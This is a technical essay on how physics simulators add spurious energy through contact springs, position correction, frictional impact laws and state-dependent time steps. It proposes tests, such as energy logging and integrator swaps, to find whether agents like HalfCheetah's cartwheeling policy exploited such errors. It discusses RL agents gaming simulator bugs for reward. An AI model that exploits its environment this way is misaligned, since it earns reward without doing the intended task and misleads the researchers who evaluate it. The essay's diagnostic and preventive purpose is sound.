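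Longer time steps can add much more energy. With a step of 0.04 s, hω is about 2.8, and the program may not detect contact until the mass is 40 mm deep. A single push then throws it out at 7 m/s, with 49 times its original energy. Cheney's robots may have gained energy in a similar way, since their long time steps let cells sink deep before any contact force acted on them.

### The mass that a contact feels

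Keeping hω below 2 requires knowing the mass that the contact spring pushes. For a stiffness of 5,000 N/m and a step of 0.01 s, the smallest safe mass is 0.125 kg. But when the floor pushes one end of a long body, it also turns the body, so that end accelerates as if it had less mass than the whole body.

*Consistent control of energy dissipation in non-spherical particle contact* (Feng, 2026) calculates this effect for an ellipsoid striking a wall. When the ellipsoid's long axis is 1.67 times its short one and it is tilted by 30 degrees, the effective mass at the contact is initially only 0.648 of its actual mass. The contact frequency is therefore about 24 percent higher than the usual formula gives, and the longest stable time step is about 20 percent shorter. Friction raises the frequency further by coupling motion along the wall to motion perpendicular to it. Evolution could produce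 the same effect through long, thin limbs that land at an angle.

Feng also derives a damping law that adjusts to the changing mass and stiffness during contact. In simulations of smooth, single impacts, the law kept the ratio of the contact point's rebound speed to its approach speed within 1 percent of the intended value. It gives a designer better control over how much energy a contact removes, but it doesn't correct the timing error in the bounce.

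### Hard contact in a symplectic method

Some simulators forbid penetration instead of resisting it with a spring. Kaufman and Pai (2010), in *Geometric Numerical Integration of Inequality Constrained, Nonsmooth Hamiltonian Systems*, prove that a one-step symplectic method with this "hard" contact added directly does not, in general, preserve energy even approximately. When the method checks for contact, it applies whatever force puts the body exactly on the surface. That force depends on the distance to the surface, not on the body's energy.

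The implicit midpoint rule can add energy at contact. Suppose a simulator using it checks for contact halfway through each step, and a 0.01 s step ends with a mass 5 mm below the floor, still moving down at 1 m/s. The mass must be on the floor at the midpoint of the next step, so it must end that step 5 mm above the floor. It therefore rises 10 mm in 0.01 s, an average velocity of 1 m/s. The rule takes this average to be the mean of the old and new velocities. Since the old velocity was −1 m/s, the new one is 3 m/s, and the kinetic energy has risen ninefold.

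Checking at the end of the step gives a different error. If the mass starts a step 5 mm above the floor, falling at 1 m/s, the step must end on the floor, so the average velocity is −0.5 m/s and the new velocity is zero. If it starts 2.5 mm above the floor, it rebounds at 0.5 m/s.

Kaufman and Pai found both kinds of error when they simulated a falling particle. The midpoint check produced everything from strong damping to unstable growth within one run. The end-of-step check only removed energy, which is why many designers prefer it, but small changes in the starting height changed how much it removed. In another test, however, it let energy grow slowly after two spheres lost their bounce and began circling each other in constant contact.

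### How position correction adds energy

An engine that solves for contact forces can stop two surfaces approaching each other, but this does not remove an overlap that already exists. Baumgarte stabilisation, which MathEngine used, removes the overlap gradually. In a common version for contacts, the engine requires the surfaces to separate at a speed of at least

βd/h,

where d is the depth of the overlap and β is the fraction of it that one step should remove. This speed becomes part of the body's motion, and the body keeps it after leaving the surface.

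Suppose β is 0.2 and a 1 kg body lies at rest 10 mm inside the ground. With a step of 0.01 s, the correction gives it a speed of 0.2 m/s and 0.02 joules of kinetic energy. With a step of 0.001 s, the correction gives it a speed of 2 m/s and 2 joules, enough to throw it about 20 cm upwards. Shortening the step therefore makes this error worse, although it reduces most integration errors.

The danger is greatest when the overlap doesn't come from motion, as when a creature grows with one part inside another. Sims's published system ran a short simulation before each trial to push such parts apart, and discarded creatures whose parts still overlapped. A body moving at speed v creates an overlap at most vh deep in a single step of length h, so the correction returns a speed of at most βv. When β is 0.2, that is at most 4 percent of the body's kinetic energy.

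At a joint, Baumgarte stabilisation acts like a damped spring that pulls separated parts together. This is probably how Ray's creatures reassembled themselves. The spring does work that the motors don't supply, so an energy balance that omits it will show spurious energy.

An engine can also move an overlapping body out of the ground without giving it velocity, but lifting a mass m by d still adds mgd of potential energy, so it is better to prevent the error. *Variational Integrators and Graph-Based Solvers for Multibody Dynamics in Maximal Coordinates* (2023) describes a first-order variational integrator that keeps joints together without stabilisation. In a drop test with hard contact, a box came to rest 43 micrometres above the ground, while MuJoCo's softer contact let the box sink into the ground.

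### Impact laws that create energy

An engine can handle a collision by changing the velocities instantly instead of simulating a spring. Under Newton's impact law, two surfaces that approach at speed u separate at speed eu, where e, the coefficient of restitution, is between 0 and 1.

Without friction, this law cannot add energy if all contacts share one value of e, as they usually do. *Nonsmooth Mechanics Based on Linear Projection Operator* (2021) shows that the energy lost in an impact is then proportional to 1 − e², which is zero when e is 1.

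Friction can break this guarantee. In the best-known example, due to Kane, a double pendulum gains kinetic energy when it strikes a rough surface. Glocker (2012) analyses why in *Energetic consistency conditions for standard impacts Part I*. The following illustrative calculation shows the same fault in a simpler object, a rod.

A uniform rod, 2 m long and 1 kg in mass, leans at 45 degrees with its lower end on the left. It moves without turning, at 0.6 m/s to the right and 1 m/s downward, so its kinetic energy is 0.68 joules. Its lower end strikes a rough floor with a coefficient of restitution of 1. The floor's upward push makes the rod turn, which swings the lower end to the left. If the coefficient of friction is at least 0.37, friction stops the end's horizontal motion, and under Newton's restitution law the end moves up at 1 m/s.

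| Direction | Impulse from the floor (N s) | Velocity of the end before (m/s) | Velocity of the end after (m/s) | Work done by the floor (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 1.025 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| To the right | 0.375 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1125 |

The work in each direction is the impulse times the average of the velocities before and after impact. The rod's energy rises from 0.68 to 0.7925 joules, a gain of 17 percent, because friction pushed the end in the direction it was already sliding. The law sets the friction impulse only to satisfy the final velocity and does not limit the work it does. For the same motion before impact, the rod gains energy whenever e is above 0.8.

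This calculation does not involve a time step, so neither a shorter step nor a better integrator can remove the error. An agent that can choose the angle and speed of its landing could exploit the error repeatedly.

Glocker breaks friction down into one-way clutches, which let two parts slide past each other in only one direction. He gives every contact and clutch its own coefficient of restitution, and proves that energy can't rise if the coefficients are all small enough or similar to one another. Ordinary friction has a coefficient of restitution of zero, so a very bouncy contact with friction may meet neither condition. *Frictional Impacts in Multibody Systems* (2021) instead works out which combinations of restitution and friction are safe for a given mechanism. The simplest choice is to set every coefficient of restitution to zero, but this removes every bounce.

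A designer who needs bounces can use Stronge's energy-based law of restitution, in which the floor returns a fixed fraction of the work it absorbed during compression. According to *The Painleve paradox in contact mechanics* (2016), the impact therefore can't add energy. This law takes more computation than Newton's single formula because the program has to follow the compression and rebound in order, including any moment when the sliding stops or reverses.

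Sources disagree on whether Poisson's law, which fixes the ratio of the impulses in compression and rebound, can add energy. *The Painleve paradox in contact mechanics* cites proofs that it cannot, while *Frictional Impacts in Multibody Systems* states that it can. The number of contacts probably explains the difference, because Poisson's law can add energy when more than one contact has friction.

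Recent robotics work still uses Newton's law. *On Solving the Dynamics of Constrained Rigid Multi-Body Systems with Kinematic Loops* (2025) combines it with friction. *The Nonsmooth Impact Direction (NSID) of Robotic Systems* (2026) uses it for frictionless impacts, in which e = 1 conserves the robot's kinetic energy.

### Time steps that depend on the state

A simulator can avoid deep penetration by shortening its steps near a contact, as Sims's published simulator did. This reduces the error in each step, but the symplectic guarantee no longer holds.

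A symplectic simulation with a fixed step nearly conserves a modified Hamiltonian that depends on the step length. If the step length changes, the simulation starts to conserve a different one, and the true energy can end up higher or lower. When the body's position or velocity determines the step length, it can change at the same points of every cycle, and the resulting energy changes can add up.

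*Random time step probabilistic methods for uncertainty quantification* (Abdulle and Garegnani, 2018) shows that a symplectic integrator can vary its time step and keep every step symplectic if it draws each step length at random, independently of the state. Choosing the step length from the state can destroy symplecticity, because neighbouring states then advance by different amounts of time.

Random steps still weaken the energy bound. Abdulle and Garegnani prove that if the variance of the step length is proportional to h²ᵖ⁺¹, where h is now the average step, the expected energy error of an integrator of order q stays of order h^q for times up to about h^(1−2p). With fixed steps, the bound lasts exponentially long. They report that for variable steps in general, the energy error can grow in proportion to time, as it does for an ordinary non-symplectic method.

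Cheney's simulator belongs in neither group. As Lehman and colleagues describe it, the step depended on the number of cells, which a robot's genes determined before the trial began. A symplectic method would therefore have had a fixed step throughout each trial, but it would still have failed because evolution could produce robots whose step was too long for the contact.

### Contact methods with energy guarantees

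The discrete-gradient method can include the energy of a springy floor in the body's stored energy. The floor's force over a step is then the change in the spring's energy divided by the distance moved, even when the mass crosses the surface during the step. In the earlier bounce, the mass would leave at exactly 1 m/s, regardless of the step length or how deep the mass was when contact was first detected. This method would have removed the free energy from Cheney's robots if the program had derived the ground's force from a single stored energy and the solver had converged at every step. The cells could still have sunk into the ground, but they would have lost kinetic energy in doing so.

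Variational collision methods avoid penetration. The program calculates the moment of impact, takes a shortened step up to it, reverses the velocity perpendicular to the surface, and finishes the step. For the single mass in the example, the result is exact. But the shortened steps depend on the state, and the energy can drift over many impacts. *Lie Group Variational Collision Integrators for a Class of Hybrid Systems* (2023) describes such a method for tumbling rigid bodies. The method is symplectic and preserves momentum by design, but its energy error grew roughly steadily in long simulations.

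Kaufman and Pai tested a similar method on a "pogo stick", two masses joined by a spring, bouncing under gravity. With a time step of 0.1 s, the energy blew up after 546 simulated seconds. They developed an alternative that keeps the time step fixed and handles many contacts at once. With this method, the energy stayed within a band for 100,000 seconds. They proved that it preserves momentum and that it is symplectic while contacts change smoothly, but they only observed the good energy behaviour across impacts and did not prove it. The method covers frictionless systems without motors, and each step needs a specialised nonlinear solver.

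Either approach would have kept Cheney's cells from sinking undetected. The collision method suits a standing robot poorly because it calculates each impact separately, and a body settling to rest can make infinitely many impacts in a finite time. Kaufman and Pai's method suits lasting contact better, but a crawling robot also needs friction.

Another approach is asynchronous contact, in which Vouga and colleagues surround each surface with a nested series of penalty springs, each stiffer than the last and starting closer to the surface. Together, the springs can stop any collision, however fast. Each spring advances independently with its own fixed time step, so a stiff contact doesn't force the whole simulation to take tiny steps. *Asynchronous Variational Integration of Interaction Potentials for Contact Mechanics* (Vouga, Harmon and colleagues, 2009) had extended the theory of asynchronous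 integrators to cover such springs. These integrators preserve momentum and a generalised form of the symplectic structure.

The program skips springs that aren't touching anything, but it must not reset their clocks. Vouga and colleagues demonstrated this with a vertical spring bouncing on a plane:

| Treatment of the impact | Energy over time |
|---|---|
| Instant impulse at each impact | Wandered at random |
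| Nested springs with fixed clocks | Small oscillations, no drift |
| Nested springs with clocks restarted at each contact | Rose steadily |

In the last case, the moment of contact determined when the springs acted, so the state controlled the clock.

Vouga and colleagues proved that the springs never let bodies pass through each other. They also proved that a simulation needs only finite computation if the bodies start apart, no wall or other scripted object moves, and outside forces add only finite energy. They did not prove that the energy stays bounded. Their friction model can't hold an object still, so a wooden block creeps down a slope however rough the surface.

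This method would have prevented the deep penetration that Cheney's robots relied on, since a robot with few cells couldn't have lengthened the time steps of the contact springs. It might not stop an agent that times its landings, because the outermost spring by itself behaves like the springy floor in the bounce example, and its fixed time step leaves the same gap between contact and the first push. The published tests included no agent that could learn to exploit this gap.

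For Sims's jumpers, the remedy that fits best is an energetically consistent impact law, which would have stopped the launch if the error was in the size of the impulse. If the error was in collision detection, it could have prevented a sudden gain in kinetic energy at the impact, but not a later position correction that threw the parts apart. Rounding the corners slightly, as *Lie Group Variational Collision Integrators for a Class of Hybrid Systems* does, would also have given the code a well-defined direction in which to push.

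None of these methods alone would have fixed Taylor and Massey's simulation, because the implicit ones all depend on the solver reaching a solution. Storing joint angles, as Sims did, would have kept the creatures' parts together, because joint angles can't describe a body whose parts have separated. The energy could still have been wrong unless the program also rejected any step whose equations it hadn't solved.

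## How to tell integrator energy from motor work

Sims's swimmers and Cheney's soft robots are documented only in short anecdotes, so nobody can measure where their energy came from. A more recent case uses MuJoCo, which anyone can still run. The energy source in that case is also unknown, but a researcher could find it with a series of tests.

### The cheetah that learned to cartwheel

In the HalfCheetah task, a flat, two-legged robot must run right as fast as possible. According to the task's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the agent chooses the torques of six joint motors, and the simulator applies each choice for five steps of 0.01 s. An episode lasts 1,000 actions, or 50 simulated seconds. Each action earns a reward equal to the robot's forward speed in metres per second, minus a control penalty of at most 0.6.

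Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this task with PETS, an algorithm that learns a model of the robot's motion and uses it to plan each action. They used a program to tune its settings, such as the learning rate and how far ahead it plans. Some of the tuned agents cartwheeled continuously instead of running. The best reached returns of about 50,000, roughly ten times that of the hand-tuned baseline.

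A return of 50,000 means an average speed of about 50 m/s, or 180 km/h. For comparison, an ordinary running agent in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) scored 9,668, or about 10 m/s. Errors in PETS's learned model can't explain the high returns, because MuJoCo calculated the motion that produced them.

Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, explain that the agents turned stumbles into cartwheels and chained these together to build up speed. In some runs, the agents moved so fast that the simulation failed with a numerical overflow. They quote a MuJoCo warning of an infinite, undefined or huge acceleration after 40.42 simulated seconds. They blame a bug that let the forward speed grow without limit, but they don't identify it.

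### What the model file rules out

Zhang and colleagues used version 3 of HalfCheetah. The Farama Foundation considers training results from versions 3 and 4 comparable, and version 4 behaves identically to the current version 5. A closely related cheetah model on Hugging Face also has a time step of 0.01 s, but doesn't specify an integrator, an air density or a viscosity. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* lists all three as options. When a model leaves them out, MuJoCo uses its semi-implicit Euler method and simulates no air.

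If the 2021 model had the same settings as the related model, it avoided unstable joint springs and unstable joint damping, two of the faults that could have driven Sims's swimmers. The related model's stiffest joint spring is 240 N m per radian, and every motorised joint has at least 0.1 kg m² of inertia, so hω stays below 0.5. A spring becomes unstable when hω reaches 2. The strongest joint damping gives hc/m of at most 0.6, and MuJoCo's Euler method treats joint damping implicitly anyway.

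The cartwheel itself is a more likely source of error. If the cheetah rolled like a wheel with a radius of 0.6 m at 50 m/s, it would turn about 48 degrees in each 0.01 s step, so the simulator would calculate only seven or eight positions per turn. A limb could pass from 20 cm above the ground to the bottom of its swing in one step. If the robot also moved its legs, its inertia would change a great deal between steps, and semi-implicit integration can steadily add energy when that happens.

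### Why the speed doesn't identify its source

The motors could have supplied the energy. If the cheetah accelerated steadily from rest and averaged 50 m/s, it finished at 100 m/s. With the related model's mass of 14 kg, it would have 70,000 joules of forward kinetic energy, and its spin could at most roughly double that. Supplying this energy over 50 seconds would require up to about 2,800 watts on average. The related model's six motors can exert 450 N m in total, so before losses they could deliver that power if the joints turned at about 6 radians per second in the direction of the torque.

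Friction with the ground also allows such a speed. Over a long run, the ground's average upward force equals the cheetah's weight, so the ground's average forward push can't exceed the coefficient of friction times that weight. With a coefficient of 0.4, the related model's value for the cheetah's own surfaces, the acceleration can't average more than 3.9 m/s², about twice what the steady run would need. At that limit, the cheetah could reach about 160 m/s in 40.42 seconds, so speed that grew without limit would have to involve false momentum. But the overflow doesn't show when the false momentum began, and the motors may have done most of the work before then.

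The lack of air could matter just as much. If the cheetah had a drag area (frontal area times drag coefficient) of 0.1 m², drag would be about 150 N at 50 m/s. The average forward force from the ground could be only 55 N, so the cheetah couldn't sustain more than about 30 m/s. An agent that exceeds this speed in a vacuum is exploiting the model, but its energy balance is correct, so changing the integrator wouldn't slow it down.

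The published returns, video and warning are therefore consistent with motor work, the lack of air in the simulation, contact errors, integration errors, or any combination of these. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Lambert and colleagues report an energy log or runs with a different time step or integrator.

### Logging the energy at every step

The first test is to run the trained agent again and log the energy at every physics step, because logging once per action would miss four of every five steps. The logged energy must include the energy stored in the joint springs, or its release would look like spurious energy.

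All the values must also come from the same moment. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found that Reacher, another MuJoCo task, combines updated joint angles with a fingertip position from an earlier stage of the step. The discrepancy was only about 6 × 10⁻⁹, and it vanished when they made MuJoCo recalculate the positions after the step. But with the Euler method, such positions can be a whole step old, and at 50 m/s the body moves half a metre in one step.

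While the cheetah is off the ground and no joint is at its stop, the change in stored energy should equal the motor work minus the losses in the joints. Any difference is spurious energy from the integrator. Contact is harder to account for, but the ground doesn't move, so it can't supply net energy. Between two moments at which the cheetah is clear of the ground, therefore,

ΔH ≤ W − D_joint,

where D_joint is the energy lost in the joints. Any excess is spurious. This test gives only a minimum, because losses at the ground may hide some of the false energy.

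A complete energy balance includes the work done by the ground, and the value for that work depends on how the program calculates it. In the earlier example of a springy floor, the mass gained 0.06 joules in the bounce. Multiplying each force by the distance moved gives 0.68 joules for the floor's work, while using the average of the old and new velocities gives the correct 0.06. The same choice affects motor work. A researcher should calculate the balance both ways. If the conclusion changes, the time step is too long to tell from the log whether the energy came from the integrator or the motors.

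An energy log can show that a simulation created energy and in which steps, but not whether the agent needed that energy. A cheetah agent that gets 5 percent of its energy from simulation errors may run almost as fast without them.

### Halving the time step

The next test applies the same motor torques with the timestep h halved. Each torque must last as long as before, so the program takes ten physics steps per action instead of five. With five, the controller would act twice as often, which can alter the real motor work.

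Different sources of energy respond differently to a shorter step, as the table shows for the same motion.

| Source | Where spurious energy appears | Effect of halving h |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Nowhere | None |
| Missing air | Nowhere | None |
| Semi-implicit step with changing inertia | In flight and on the ground | Total falls by about half |
| Timing of contact with a springy floor | In bounces | Largest gain per bounce falls to about a quarter |
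| Newton's impact law with friction | In impacts | None |
| Baumgarte correction of an overlap that doesn't come from motion | While the overlap closes | Total rises about fourfold |

These patterns apply only when the step is short enough to follow the motion, and a step that covers a 48-degree turn is too long. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured energy drift in Acrobot, a two-link pendulum simulated with RK4. The relative drift was 3.55 × 10⁻³ at the standard step of 0.2 s, 4.19 × 10⁻⁶ at 0.05 s and 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ at 0.01 s. It therefore fell about 850-fold and then about 280-fold, whereas drift proportional to h⁴ would have fallen 256-fold and then 625-fold. Even a pendulum without contact can depart from the expected pattern, so the test needs several step sizes.

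Chaos is a more serious problem because it makes tiny differences between two simulations grow until they no longer resemble each other. When Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael simulated a cart with a double pendulum in different software releases, the results differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after the first step, but the difference grew tenfold every 32 steps. If the cheetah's motion diverged at that rate, an initial difference of 10⁻⁴ from halving h would become large after about 128 steps. The cheetah might then stumble because the recorded torques no longer matched its position, even if its speed hadn't come from integration errors.

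The researcher can avoid this by restarting the simulator from many saved states and running only one action from each state at each step size. The spurious energy in these short runs doesn't depend on the long-term path. Averaging over many states also reduces the effect of the exact time a limb touches the ground. But this test covers only motions that the original agent performed.

Shortening the time step changes contact as well as integration, so it can't separate the two by itself. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) retrained a simulated humanoid in MuJoCo with a step of 1/60 s, much longer than the standard one. Its joint accelerations became nearly five times as large across three training runs, which they attribute to spikes in the contact forces. The integrator stayed the same, although they describe the test as isolating it. They didn't report an energy balance, so the larger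 accelerations don't show that the humanoid gained energy.

### Changing one part of the simulator at a time

To separate integrator error from contact error, the researcher should run the same saved states with four combinations: the original integrator and contact model, only the integrator changed, only the contact model changed, and both changed. The run with both changed is necessary because the errors can interact. For example, if integrator error makes a body spin faster, its limbs strike the ground harder.

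RK4 is a good replacement integrator for the flight phase because it conserved energy far better than MuJoCo's semi-implicit methods in tests without contact. MuJoCo's fully implicit method would be a poor choice because it can remove energy. If the cheetah slowed down with that method, the cause could be numerical damping rather than the loss of a false energy source, so the researcher should compare the energy balance as well as the speed.

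Changing the contact model also changes the physics, so a softer floor can slow even a runner that gains no energy from simulation error. To isolate contact errors, the replacement should have nearly the same stiffness and friction but a guaranteed energy balance, such as a springy floor with a discrete-gradient force. If the spurious energy disappears with the new floor but not with the new integrator, the contact model was the source. If either change removes it, the exploit depended on both the contact model and the integrator.

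A separate run with air in the simulator would measure how much the cheetah benefits from the vacuum. The researcher should make this change last, because a poorly calculated drag force can itself add energy.

In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) trained controllers for a pendulum with semi-implicit Euler and for a pole on a cart with explicit Euler, then tested them with other integrators or time steps. They also replaced the neural networks with smaller networks and short formulas. The formulas performed badly for a long time from many more starting states. A controller can therefore fail under a new integrator because it isn't robust, even if it never depended on integrator energy.

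*Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (2020) describes agents trained in one engine and tested in others. Switching engines can change the integrator, contact model and coordinates at once, so you can't tell which one caused a drop in reward.

### Retraining the agent

The final test is to train new agents in the corrected simulator, because a repair that stops one motion may leave another exploit open. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, the learned simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately, but training took some agents far from the recorded data. The policies that later fell had visited states and commands in training that were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from that data than those of a successful policy. Replaying old cheetah motions could similarly miss new integration errors.

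Without retraining, the test would also be unfair to PETS. Its planner relies on a model learned in the original simulator, so it may plan badly in the corrected one even if the motors can power the cartwheel.

Retraining is also an imperfect test because the new agents may never discover the cartwheel. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one tuning method returned agents to an earlier checkpoint when their performance fell. This prevented the stumbles that led to cartwheels, and most of its agents scored around 10,000 when it tuned the planner. The best settings also didn't transfer reliably between runs. A fair comparison therefore needs many runs and a new search for good settings in each simulator. If a new agent cartwheels just as fast with a correct energy balance, integration errors weren't necessary. If none does, the cartwheel may have depended on those errors, or the agents may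 just not have found it.

Similar returns don't show that the simulators have similar physics. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael gave Acrobot agents extra rewards based on an energy formula, and the agents learned about as well when the formula came from a system with a mass error of 100 percent. So the researcher also has to log the energy of the retrained agents.

No published experiment appears to have trained the same agent separately under different integrators while holding everything else fixed. Fu and colleagues retrained with a different step size, and Cyranka and colleagues changed the integrator only in testing. Running such an experiment on HalfCheetah and logging the energy would directly test whether a better integrator removes an exploit that the agent would otherwise learn.

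### Penalising energy violations during training

Some researchers leave the simulator alone and change the training instead. *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization* presents PIPER, which adds a physics penalty to the objective of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. A neural network predicts the joint accelerations a that would follow from the agent's torques τ. PIPER takes the robot's mass matrix M and other forces c from MuJoCo and calculates the residual

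r = Ma + c − τ.

The residual r is zero when the prediction satisfies the equation of motion, and the agent receives a penalty proportional to the square of r. For tasks that involve pushing or sliding an object, the network's training also includes an energy term that compares the rate of change of the arm's energy with the power from its motors.

The PIPER team tested a simulated seven-joint arm with five training runs per method. In a reaching task, PIPER cut one standard algorithm's final error from 7.55 to 2.15 mm, and the algorithm reached 95 percent success after 13,250 training steps instead of 24,250. In a sliding task, success rose from 85 to 92 percent. Training took about 15 to 20 percent longer with PIPER.

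The researchers say that the energy term prevents agents from exploiting integration errors, but they didn't measure spurious energy or change the integrator or time step. PIPER's better results could instead come from smoother learning.

The equations also cast doubt on the claim. An Euler step calculates the acceleration by solving the equation of motion at the old state, so the residual r is zero even if the step creates energy. In the first step of the earlier explicit Euler example, the total energy rose by 0.005 joules, although both the residual and the difference between the rate of energy change and the power supplied were zero. A penalty can detect this error only if it compares the energy before and after the whole step.

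*Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design, called H-EARS. It rewards decreases in the agent's stored energy and penalizes increases, in a form that doesn't change which behaviour is best in the long run. H-EARS also penalizes large motor commands, and this penalty does change the best behaviour. The paper shows that the energy reward hardly discourages an agent from reversing its motors at full strength on every step, because the energy changes from opposite torques nearly cancel. The penalty on motor commands applies every time. Removing that penalty reduced performance by 17.2 percent on a four-legged robot and 20.7 percent on a one-legged hopper.

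Neither part of H-EARS checks the energy balance. An agent that gained false energy with weak motor commands would avoid most of the effort penalty, so the penalty could make such an exploit more attractive. HalfCheetah's own control cost has the same limitation. At 50 m/s, its maximum of 0.6 per action is also negligible compared with the reward for speed.

A more direct penalty would use the spurious energy measured by the simulator. It should apply to the running total and allow for the temporary energy error of a symplectic method, because penalizing every brief rise would discourage harmless motion. The program should also limit energy gains and losses separately. Otherwise an agent could gain false energy while accelerating, then cancel it in the total by using numerical damping to help it brake.
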